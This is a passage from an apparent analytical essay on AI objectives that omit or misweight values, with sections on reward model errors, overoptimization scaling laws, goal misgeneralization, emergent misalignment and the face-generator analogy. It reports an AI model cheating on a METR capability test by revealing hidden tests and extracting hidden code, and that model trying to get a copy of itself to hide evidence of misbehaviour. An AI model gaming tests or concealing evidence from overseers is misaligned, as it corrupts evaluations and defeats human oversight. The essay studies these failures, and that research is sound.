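The logarithm produces this jump by breaking a condition of Berge's theorem, which requires a continuous utility on a compact choice set. The set of allocations is compact if it includes those that spend nothing on some good, but the logarithm falls to minus infinity there, so the utility isn't continuous on the whole set. Excluding those allocations makes the utility continuous, but the set is no longer compact. Vajda and Österreicher deal with a similar difficulty in investment theory by defining an "effective domain", the set of portfolios whose expected logarithmic growth is finite.

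The uniform error is infinite even for the proxy with weights between 0.20 and 0.30, because the gap between the two scores grows without limit as spending on the first or last good approaches zero. The 2ε bound is therefore useless here, although the actual loss is only 1%.

The loss is still continuous near four equal weights because the logarithm also gives extreme allocations very low proxy scores. If every weight is at least 0.2, an allocation that scores above −2 must spend at least e^(−10), or about 0.000045, on each good. The best allocations score about −1.4, so they all meet this minimum. Extended versions of Berge's theorem can use this kind of condition in place of compactness. The condition fails as a weight approaches zero, because the proxy then barely penalizes spending almost nothing on that good.

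### Goods that can replace one another

Leaving out a good does much less harm if the others can partly make up for it. Let the true utility be √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + √x₄. The best allocation spends 0.25 on each good, for a utility of 4 × 0.5 = 2. An AI that ignores the fourth good spends a third of the budget on each of the others, for a utility of 3 × √(1/3) ≈ 1.73, about 13% lower. Doubling this utility takes four times the budget, so the omission does as much harm as losing 25% of the budget.

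An AI that optimizes a weighted sum of square roots spends in proportion to the squares of its weights. With a weight of 0.01 on the fourth good and the rest shared equally, it loses 23.5% of the budget's worth. Reducing that weight to zero raises the loss to 25%, so the loss grows gradually up to the point of omission. Slight misweighting loses somewhat more than under the logarithm, because the AI reacts more strongly to the weights. The proxy with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 loses 2% of the budget's worth, compared with 1% under the logarithm.

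With both logarithmic and square-root utility, the marginal utility of spending on a good grows without limit as that spending approaches zero. They differ in the total utility lost as spending falls to zero, which is infinite for the logarithm and finite for the square root.

A limited loss can still be large. If we replace the square roots with tenth roots, ignoring one good lowers utility by about 23%, as much as losing 92% of the budget would. How bad that is depends on whether we care about the percentage of utility lost or the resources wasted.

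Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a model in which no good can replace another. They treat the value of the future as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a future of happy and free clones could be far from ideal. They illustrate this with factors that are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

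The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a product of the four goods ranks allocations exactly as the logarithmic utility does, but the sizes of the losses differ. The proxy with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 loses 4% of the product, and the proxy with a weight of 0.01 on one good loses 91%. Omitting a good makes the product zero, so the loss is 100% rather than infinite. The product is also continuous at zero, so Berge's conditions hold again. The loss was therefore infinite partly because of the logarithmic scale, but on either scale leaving out one good cancels whatever the others could have contributed.

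So omission is catastrophic only if the outcome becomes completely or nearly worthless as the missing attribute approaches zero. Yudkowsky assumes this for boredom and some other parts of human value. The assumption is easy to accept for consciousness, if a universe that nobody experiences has no value, but more doubtful for variety. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, hold values that would allow endless repetition of an optimal experience. For them, a future without boredom might lose little or nothing.

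### A floor under each good

An omission also does limited damage if something prevents the missing attribute from falling to zero. Return to logarithmic utility, and suppose that at least 0.05 of the budget must go to each good, whatever the AI prefers. An AI that ignores the fourth good still spends 0.05 on it and divides the remaining 0.95 among the others. The loss is

0.25 × log(0.25/0.05) + 0.75 × log(0.25/0.317) ≈ 0.225,

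or about 20% of the budget's worth. A floor of 0.01 gives a loss of 45%, the same as a proxy weight of 0.01, because both lead to the same spending. The floor also satisfies Berge's conditions, since the remaining allocations form a compact set on which the logarithm is continuous.

If a floor stays fixed while the budget grows, the AI achieves a smaller share of what is possible, but the outcome still improves. With a floor of 0.05 and a budget that rises from 1 to 1,000, the result is as good as spending about 148 units perfectly. About 85% of the budget's worth is wasted, but the result is far better than anything possible with a budget of 1. A fixed floor can therefore prevent catastrophe while giving up most of what could have been achieved. It works only if the AI can't remove it, and a more capable AI may find ways around a legal or physical protection that once held.

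In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model people who want more of every attribute but have limited resources, so some attributes can keep rising only if others fall. The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This isn't necessarily disastrous, but their main theorem shows that optimization eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level u or below under two further assumptions: for every utility level, the possible states with at least that much true utility form a compact set, and the lower limit on an omitted attribute is low enough for the chosen u. The compactness assumption holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, each unit increase in an attribute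 uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the square-root example, the lower limit of zero isn't low enough for a disaster, because ignoring one good never loses more than 13% of utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the AI can't make things worse if it has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level and the proxy values the other attributes correctly. Suppose spending on four goods starts at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the AI may not change the last amount. It spends 0.3 on each of the first three goods, and the result improves from 89% to 91% of what a perfectly spent budget would achieve. They acknowledge that this is hard to do in practice, because designers would have to protect many attributes they haven't identified.

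People could instead keep changing the proxy. As spending on a neglected good falls, each extra unit becomes more valuable, so the good's absence should become more noticeable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can guarantee improvement by regularly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, until the most important ones matter equally. This guarantee requires that the AI not waste resources, not change the world too quickly for people to respond, and let them change its objective. People must also notice what is missing in order to know which attributes matter most.

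### How learning could leave an attribute out

Grace thinks that forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory. She guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan for AI in 2009, when Yudkowsky published his essay, and that people kept his conclusion after machine learning changed the plan. Learning from examples avoids this mistake, but it could leave out an attribute in other ways.

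A learned objective may leave out an attribute because the attribute never varied in the data. Its contribution to the score is then a constant, and no number of examples can reveal its weight. In a simple linear model with a penalty on large weights, training sets that weight to exactly zero. If the attribute varies a little, the data provide some information about its weight. With n examples, the error in the estimated weight is proportional to 1/√n and inversely proportional to how widely the attribute varies, so an attribute that varies a hundredth as much needs 10,000 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

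A system that learns values from human data is unlikely to leave out boredom, because human life contains plenty of both repetition and novelty, and people complain about the repetition. It is more likely to leave out consciousness. Every scientific discovery in the historical record involved conscious people, so the system can't learn from that record whether a discovery would matter if nobody were conscious of it. But philosophers and novelists have written about such cases, and the system might learn the distinction from their work.

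An attribute can also drop out of a learner's values because something that usually accompanies it takes its place. In ordinary life, helping a friend and feeling that you have helped nearly always occur together. Such cases don't determine whether a learner will value the help, the feeling or a mixture of both, as with the safe goods and the reassuring footage in the warehouse example.

Suppose the fourth good in the budget example is real help, and the AI can also buy the feeling of help, which has no true value. If the proxy splits the weight of 0.25 equally between them, the AI spends 0.125 of the budget on each, and the loss is 0.25 × log 2 ≈ 0.17, equivalent to losing about 16% of the budget. If the proxy puts all the weight on the feeling, the AI spends nothing on real help, and the loss is unlimited under logarithmic utility.

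Moorhouse and MacAskill give a larger example of the same problem. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists of good experiences, getting what one wants, or a list of goods that also includes knowledge and friendship. Today, following any of these accounts would lead to fairly similar choices, because money, education and health help people by all three standards. But a very advanced civilization could create beings that live in bliss without knowledge or friendship, or that get everything they want but have few good experiences. Present-day data might therefore not reveal which account an AI has learned, even though the difference could later determine most of the value of the future. Experiments can test how often trained networks learn such a substitute for the intended attribute, using cases where the two differ.

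Designers can leave out attributes they know matter because those attributes are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely difficult, so the designers reward only revenue and quality. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes.

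Learning can also get the weights nearly right and still cause an omission, if it gets the shape of the utility wrong. Suppose the training examples include only allocations that spend between 0.20 and 0.30 on each good, and the true utility is again logarithmic. Over that range, the formula

log 0.25 − 1 + 1.04x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.96x₄

is always within about 0.025 of the true utility. It includes all four goods and gives them nearly equal weights. But it has no diminishing returns, so an AI that optimizes it spends the entire budget on the first good and nothing on the other three. With square-root utility, spending everything on one good would cut utility in half, compared with a loss of 13% from forgetting a single good but getting the shape right. Checking that an objective mentions every attribute is therefore not enough. It also has to recognize how bad things become when an attribute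 is scarce, and ordinary examples may contain little evidence about that.

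## What errors trained objectives contain, and what happens under pressure

Experiments can test whether trained objectives have small errors everywhere or large errors in a few places. Most of these experiments study reward models, because researchers can give them any text and read off a score.

### The same answers in different words

RewardBench is a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters its questions and answers in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some changes are slight, such as paraphrases, typos or extra spaces around punctuation. Others are tricks, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a wrong one.

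The table gives the accuracy of two reward models, one trained in the standard way and one trained with an extra incentive to give paraphrases similar scores. Guessing would get 50%.

| Type of question | Standard, ordinary text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, ordinary text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
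| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Leading reward models, both large and small, had the same weakness, and on some alterations they did worse than guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, correct answers always put the result in a box, while wrong answers put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. Some of the original accuracy was probably due to the layout of the answers rather than their mathematics.

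People chose these alterations by hand, without aiming at any particular model, whereas an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. To imitate this search, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find poor answers that scored highly and were unlike those in the reward model's training data. It found them reliably, even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. So a language model can find at least some large errors. Adding the bad answers to the training data made the reward model more robust and improved the systems trained with it, which gives some support to Grace's view that more data helps.

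### Errors that lean one way

Reward models also make errors on ordinary inputs, and many of these errors are systematic. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. On questions that each model could otherwise judge correctly, the models favoured a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested it. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

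The oldest of the five models favours long answers. Developers of the newer ones selected training data to remove this preference, but several of the resulting models penalize length instead, so a short wrong answer can beat a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting for one misleading feature, such as length or flattery, can redirect optimization towards the others, because each carries some information about quality and they are correlated with one another.

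Some of these biases begin in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models learn to favour length because longer answers are often more comprehensive. Stating the right values doesn't guarantee that the data will reflect them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model compared answers using the constitution for Claude, a document of principles that explicitly discourages flattery. A reward model fitted to those comparisons rewarded flattery anyway. The researchers could prevent this by forbidding a positive weight on flattery, but such rules cover only the faults someone has listed.

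A reward model with this kind of bias can still select good answers. Suppose that quality and flattery vary independently among a language model's answers, each with a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model scores quality plus 0.3 times flattery. Picking the highest-quality answer out of 1,000 would raise quality by about 3.24 standard deviations above average. Picking the answer with the highest reward score would raise it by 3.10, only 4% less. But it would also raise flattery by 0.93 standard deviations, which users would notice. The 4% doesn't include any harm from that extra flattery, so the total damage depends on how harmful the flattery is.

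### The rise and fall of true reward

In that example, quality keeps rising no matter how many answers the reward model compares. Trained reward models often behave differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, as the standard of truth because human judgments are expensive. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The paper trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. It then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score.

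Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The formulas that fit the change in gold score are

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

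With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.316, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at about 32 samples, with a gain of 0.79 standard deviations. By 60,000 samples, the gain has disappeared. Halving β moves the peak to about 60,000 samples and doubles the peak gain to 1.58.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. A similar pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods when another language model is the judge, though a quadratic in d fits about equally well.

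If quality and the proxy's errors were independent and both normally distributed, the errors would only slow the rise in the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer is better might learn to reward length, and then keep rewarding it in answers that are already far too long.

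The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If people mistakenly approve of an answer and the gold model has learned to score it highly, the experiment counts the mistake as a success. The models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can.

### What moves the peak

As the proxy reward model gained parameters, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data.

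Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained each size of proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold gain over this range closely followed

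a + b × √(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to the results.

This growth is very slow. If the formula continued to hold, a second gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fits almost as well and gives 150 million.

However, slow growth doesn't necessarily mean that large errors remain. When answer quality is normally distributed, even a perfect judge's gain from choosing among n answers grows only as about √(log n). In a simplified model of this case, Aouad and colleagues prove that the achievable gain is limited by both the number of comparisons and the KL divergence that developers allow. A hundred times as many comparisons supports roughly 10 to 100 times as many samples, so a developer who collects more data can optimize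 harder but should still stop at some point.

Training several reward models and combining their scores can also move the peak. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models' scores differed, prevented any fall in the gold score under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers. Taking the average did not always prevent a fall when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty.

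Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overscoring a given bad answer. If their errors are independent, all five overscore it only once in 100,000 times, so taking the lowest score is very effective. But if a shared flaw makes them all overscore 2% of bad answers, adding more models with the same flaw can't bring the rate below 2%. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text), but some kinds of exploitation remained because every member made similar mistakes.

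### How much imperfect rewards can achieve

The same experiments by Gao and colleagues provide considerable evidence that training can work despite errors in the objective. Optimizing an imperfect proxy first improved the gold score, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept the improvement. Using a more capable language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

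Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy comparisons, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The peak still rose with more data, along nearly the same kind of curve. A third of the labels can be wrong without spoiling the result if the mistakes are random and fall mostly on pairs close in quality. Shared mistakes, such as a general preference for flattery, don't average out.

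Even real biases can do less harm than they appear to. Fein and colleagues removed nearly all the correlation between length and reward among competing answers to mathematics questions. When each reward model chose from 64 answers, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the length bias did little harm there. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase-trained reward models also improved results only moderately. Language models aligned with them won at most 59% of comparisons against those aligned with a standard reward model, where 50% would mean no difference. Shang and colleagues found that some reward errors even speed up learning.

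Fein and colleagues reduced several biases by removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation of an answer. When they tried this with the flattery bias, the model agreed less often with users who were wrong, but it also lost useful behaviour, such as agreeing with users who were right.

These results mostly concern answers to single questions, under moderate optimization and with a judge available to notice when quality starts to fall. They support the claim that an imperfect objective can improve a system, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a more capable system finds an untested strategy.

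### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such failures in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained agents on them, mainly varying the size of the agents' neural networks.

In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to keep journeys short, and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This let the many cars already on the highway go faster, which raised the average speed, but the average journey time also rose because the stopped car never finished its journey. The proxy was the same for every network, but, as with the repaired switch at the railway junction, the more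 capable agent could reach an option that the weaker one couldn't.

Pan and colleagues call a sudden change of this kind a *phase transition*. The table groups their results by the type of flaw.

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right attributes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
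| A measure of only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Proxies with the wrong weights did better than the others, which fits Grace's distinction between misweighting a value and leaving it out. One proxy in the second row left out the political cost of epidemic restrictions. But nine proxies are too few to establish failure rates, and a misweighted proxy can still do harm. In the Atari game, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when an agent trained for longer.

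In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. Under four of the nine proxies, however, the true reward did not fall as networks grew. One of these proxies rewarded an Atari pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks earned more true reward under it because they survived longer.

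Researchers invented these flaws, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often training produces similar ones. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that good results from weaker systems show an objective is safe for stronger ones. The smooth curves of Gao and colleagues are consistent with this, because their language models had no comparable new strategy to find.

### A correlate that replaced the goal

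An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that contains no error. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to avoid enemies and reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

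During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same actions, so the error measured on the training levels would have been zero under either goal. This is a small, observed case of the problem with real help and the feeling of help, and it occurred even though the designers had stated what they wanted correctly.

The error was also easy to correct. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins at random within the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one. A little variation was enough, but the researchers knew which correlate to separate from the goal. Nobody has a complete list of the correlates for an AI system that learns human values.

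### Narrow training with broad effects

The CoinRun agent kept a wrong goal that its training had never tested. Language models can also change in areas that their latest training didn't cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training language models to write insecure code without warning the user led them to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen in a control where the code was just as insecure but the users in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The models had apparently learned from the context as well as the code.

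This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, concerns how training data shapes an objective. Faulty examples of one narrow task can change a system's behaviour on many others. Whether this counts as a failure of continuity depends on how we measure the change in the data. The insecure code is a tiny addition to the rest of the language model's training data, but it makes up all of the data in the final stage of training.

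In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) find that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. They tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples, so the broad change wasn't merely an accident of one schedule. They could also partly predict the answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that the new behaviour draws on patterns the model already had.

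Emergent misalignment is dangerous because it affects a model's behavior broadly, but that also makes it easier to detect. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary questions, a test with 300 random questions has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The same test would almost certainly miss an error that occurs on one input in a billion. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that faults can spread, but it isn't an example of the hidden, narrow errors that worry Jenner and Treutlein.

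### Cheating on a test of capability

A test from June 2026 shows how far a proxy and its target can diverge in a highly capable system. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how one scores these attempts.

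| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If the true aim is to complete tasks within the rules, a score that counts cheating as success makes the time horizon look at least 24 times as long as the strictest estimate. Not all of that difference is a loss caused by cheating, because although the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, it might have failed others whatever it did. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

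The test shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could find ways to score well that the test's designers hadn't intended, and that it used them. In the terms of the continuity argument, its choice set had grown to include options for which the score was badly wrong. The result doesn't establish what the model values, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

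METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured, because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had reported other incidents from its own monitoring. METR thinks more serious tendencies would probably have been noticed too. It would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught the model to hide them. OpenAI's reports already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

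## What face generators show about learned values

Grace's evidence about trained systems comes from pictures of faces. Yudkowsky gives examples of values that lack one component. Grace replies that faces are "fragile" in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She looked at This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, and found almost none that were blatantly misshapen. The one exception she recalls was a face made of neon green goo, and she guesses that developers could make such failures quite rare if they cared to.

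She concludes that learning from data might not leave out parts of human value either. She also suggests that an AI that learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces might act on them better than she does.

Grace shows eight unselected faces from the site. Eight good faces in a row are weak evidence about rare failures, because a generator that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing them. Her wider experience of the site is better evidence. Few people dispute that its faces are usually convincing, but there is disagreement about what that implies for AI values.

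### How a generator makes a face

The site used StyleGAN, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers, called latents, into an image. The *discriminator* receives both real photographs and generated images, and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart, and the generator to make images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

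StyleGAN converts 512 latents into settings for each stage of drawing the image. Settings for the early stages control broad features such as pose and face shape, and those for later stages control details such as colouring. After training, the website needs only the generator. It picks new random values for the latents and displays the resulting image, without searching for a high-scoring one.

We can work out what an ideal discriminator learns. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among the photographs and g(x) its probability among the generator's images. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, standard training chooses its estimate D(x) to maximize

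p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)).

An image three times as common among photographs as among generated images therefore gets a score of 0.75. As the generator improves, g approaches p, and the score approaches 0.5 for every image that either source produces. For images that neither source produces, such as random static, the formula gives 0/0, so training doesn't directly constrain the score.

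A discriminator's score therefore measures how photographs differ from the generator's current output, not how much an image looks like a face, so the image with the highest score could be almost anything.

### The exchange over the most face-like image

Soares replied to Grace on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but objected that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

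Defenders of the analogy thought this request was confused. They said that for a generator, it most naturally means asking for the face at the most probable setting of the latents, which is zero for every latent. One of them posted that face from a version of StyleGAN, and it looks ordinary. They added that one could instead search for the image that maximizes a discriminator's or classifier's score, but that people don't use these models that way.

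The zero-latent image doesn't answer Soares, however. The most probable latents needn't even produce the most probable image, because a generator can spread some latents over a wide range of images and squeeze others into a narrow one. Suppose a generator's single latent has a standard normal distribution, with a density of about 0.40 at zero and 0.24 at one. If the generator stretches the range around zero by a factor of ten and leaves the range around one unchanged, the corresponding images have densities of about 0.04 and 0.24, so the image at one is six times as probable.

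The most probable example of something usually isn't the best one. Critics of the analogy pointed out that the most probable essay under a model of human essays might be one word long. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a way to judge quality that still works when an essay is better than usual.

The same critics objected that a generator and a utility function are different kinds of object. A generator turns random numbers into an image, while a utility function scores outcomes so that a search can pick the highest-scoring one. The utility function therefore has to stay accurate for any outcome the search finds, which is much harder than modelling typical examples. The counterpart of a face generator would be a system that produces typical human plans.

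Jenner and Treutlein also think the face example shows only that AI systems can sample well from an existing distribution. That isn't enough for superhuman performance, because nobody has examples of it for a system to learn from. The obvious alternative is to optimize against a discriminator, but they note that current systems don't withstand this.

Defenders could answer that StyleGAN already draws more realistic faces than almost any person can, but it learned to do so from photographs. If it had been trained on children's drawings, it would leave out noses about as often as the children did. Data about human values are in some ways more like the drawings, because they consist largely of what people say and do, including their oversights. So StyleGAN's success is a reason to expect learned values to be as complete as the data, but not more complete.

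Some participants also suspected that an image designed to excite the face-detecting cells in a human brain as much as possible would look bizarre. If so, people's concept of a face would fail under unlimited optimization, but it works for them because they don't search for such images. This fits Turner's view that capable agents don't search for whatever their own values would score highest. But it doesn't make a system safe if it does search this way, such as one that ranks plans with a learned score and carries out the highest-scoring plan.

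### Complete but not robust

The participants were often arguing about different claims. One is that a learned model leaves out nothing important, and another is that it withstands optimization. A defender of Grace said in the same discussion that Grace was making only the first claim, which seemed well supported even though classifiers that withstand attack are very hard to build.

A model can be complete without being robust. For example, a score might give one point for every eye, nose, mouth and ear it detects. It includes all of these features and ranks a normal face above one without a nose, but it ranks a face with five noses higher still. An incomplete score can be harmless when the search is limited. If a score ignores noses but is used only to choose among photographs of people, the chosen face will almost certainly have a nose.

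Looking at faces one at a time can't fully show whether a generator leaves anything out either. A generator that always produced the same flawless face would never omit a nose, but its output would show almost nothing of how faces vary. GANs are prone to a milder form of this problem, called *mode collapse*, in which some kinds of image disappear from the output. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom is more like this failure than like a missing nose, because each moment of its repeated experience may be excellent and the fault is visible only in the whole series.

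People are also much better judges of faces than of outcomes. Almost anyone can spot a badly formed face, so developers can find a generator's mistakes and correct them. The people checking the footage in the warehouse example couldn't do this. A generator's rare failures also do little harm, since anyone who gets a bad image can reload the page, but a single bad decision by an AI may be irreversible.

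### Images that maximize a classifier's score

Researchers had carried out versions of Soares's test long before 2022, using classifiers instead of discriminators. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took networks that recognized photographs or handwritten digits well and searched for images that those networks would label with high confidence. They used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter images and keep the best-scoring ones, and gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the score. They found images that no human could recognize but that the networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, including white static labelled as a lion.

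A classifier trained only on photographs can learn to tell lions from libraries perfectly without learning how to classify images of static. Google's DeepDream program, released in 2015, made a related effect famous. It alters a picture to strengthen the patterns a network detects in it, and tends to fill skies and landscapes with eyes and dogs' faces.

These results support Soares, but they depend on how the classifier was trained. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, repeated the exercise with *adversarially robust* classifiers. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the training images. Robust training minimizes

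average over images of [ worst error over all small changes to the image ].

In each round, an optimizer looks for tiny pixel changes that mislead the classifier, and the classifier is then trained to label the altered images correctly. The classifier can no longer rely on patterns too faint for people to notice, so raising its score for "dog" requires visible changes that make the image look more like a dog.

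To generate an image of a dog, Santurkar and colleagues started with a blurry random seed that matched dog pictures in their average colours and in how those colours vary together. They then changed the pixels to maximize the classifier's score for "dog", while staying within a fixed distance of the seed. The images were varied and fairly realistic, even though the classifier had never been trained to generate images. The same method turned horses into zebras and rough sketches into natural-looking animals.

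This is the best experimental evidence for the optimists, because a learned score mostly held up under a direct search for high-scoring images. It also shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The classifier identified only 45% of test images correctly. Standard networks of the same design identify far more, but their highest-scoring images look like noise.

The quality measurements were mixed, however. The table compares the images with those from BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The *Inception Score* is higher when another classifier can identify the images confidently. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

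| Source of images | Inception Score | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.9 | – |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

Santurkar and colleagues explain that images made by maximizing one classifier's score also tend to make other classifiers very confident, which raises the Inception Score. So the method beat BigGAN on the measure most like its own objective and did much worse on the other. Robust training also didn't ensure that a classifier had learned the intended concept. One of their horse-and-zebra classifiers apparently relied on the backgrounds instead of the animals, a problem they expect richer training data to fix.

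The search also had to stay near a seed that already resembled the right kind of picture, and robust training covers only small changes to real images. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the highest-scoring possible image would look like.

Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, offer a way to combine sampling with a score. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. In *classifier guidance*, a classifier pushes each step towards a chosen label. In its ideal form, this multiplies an image's original probability by

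(classifier's probability for the label)ˢ,

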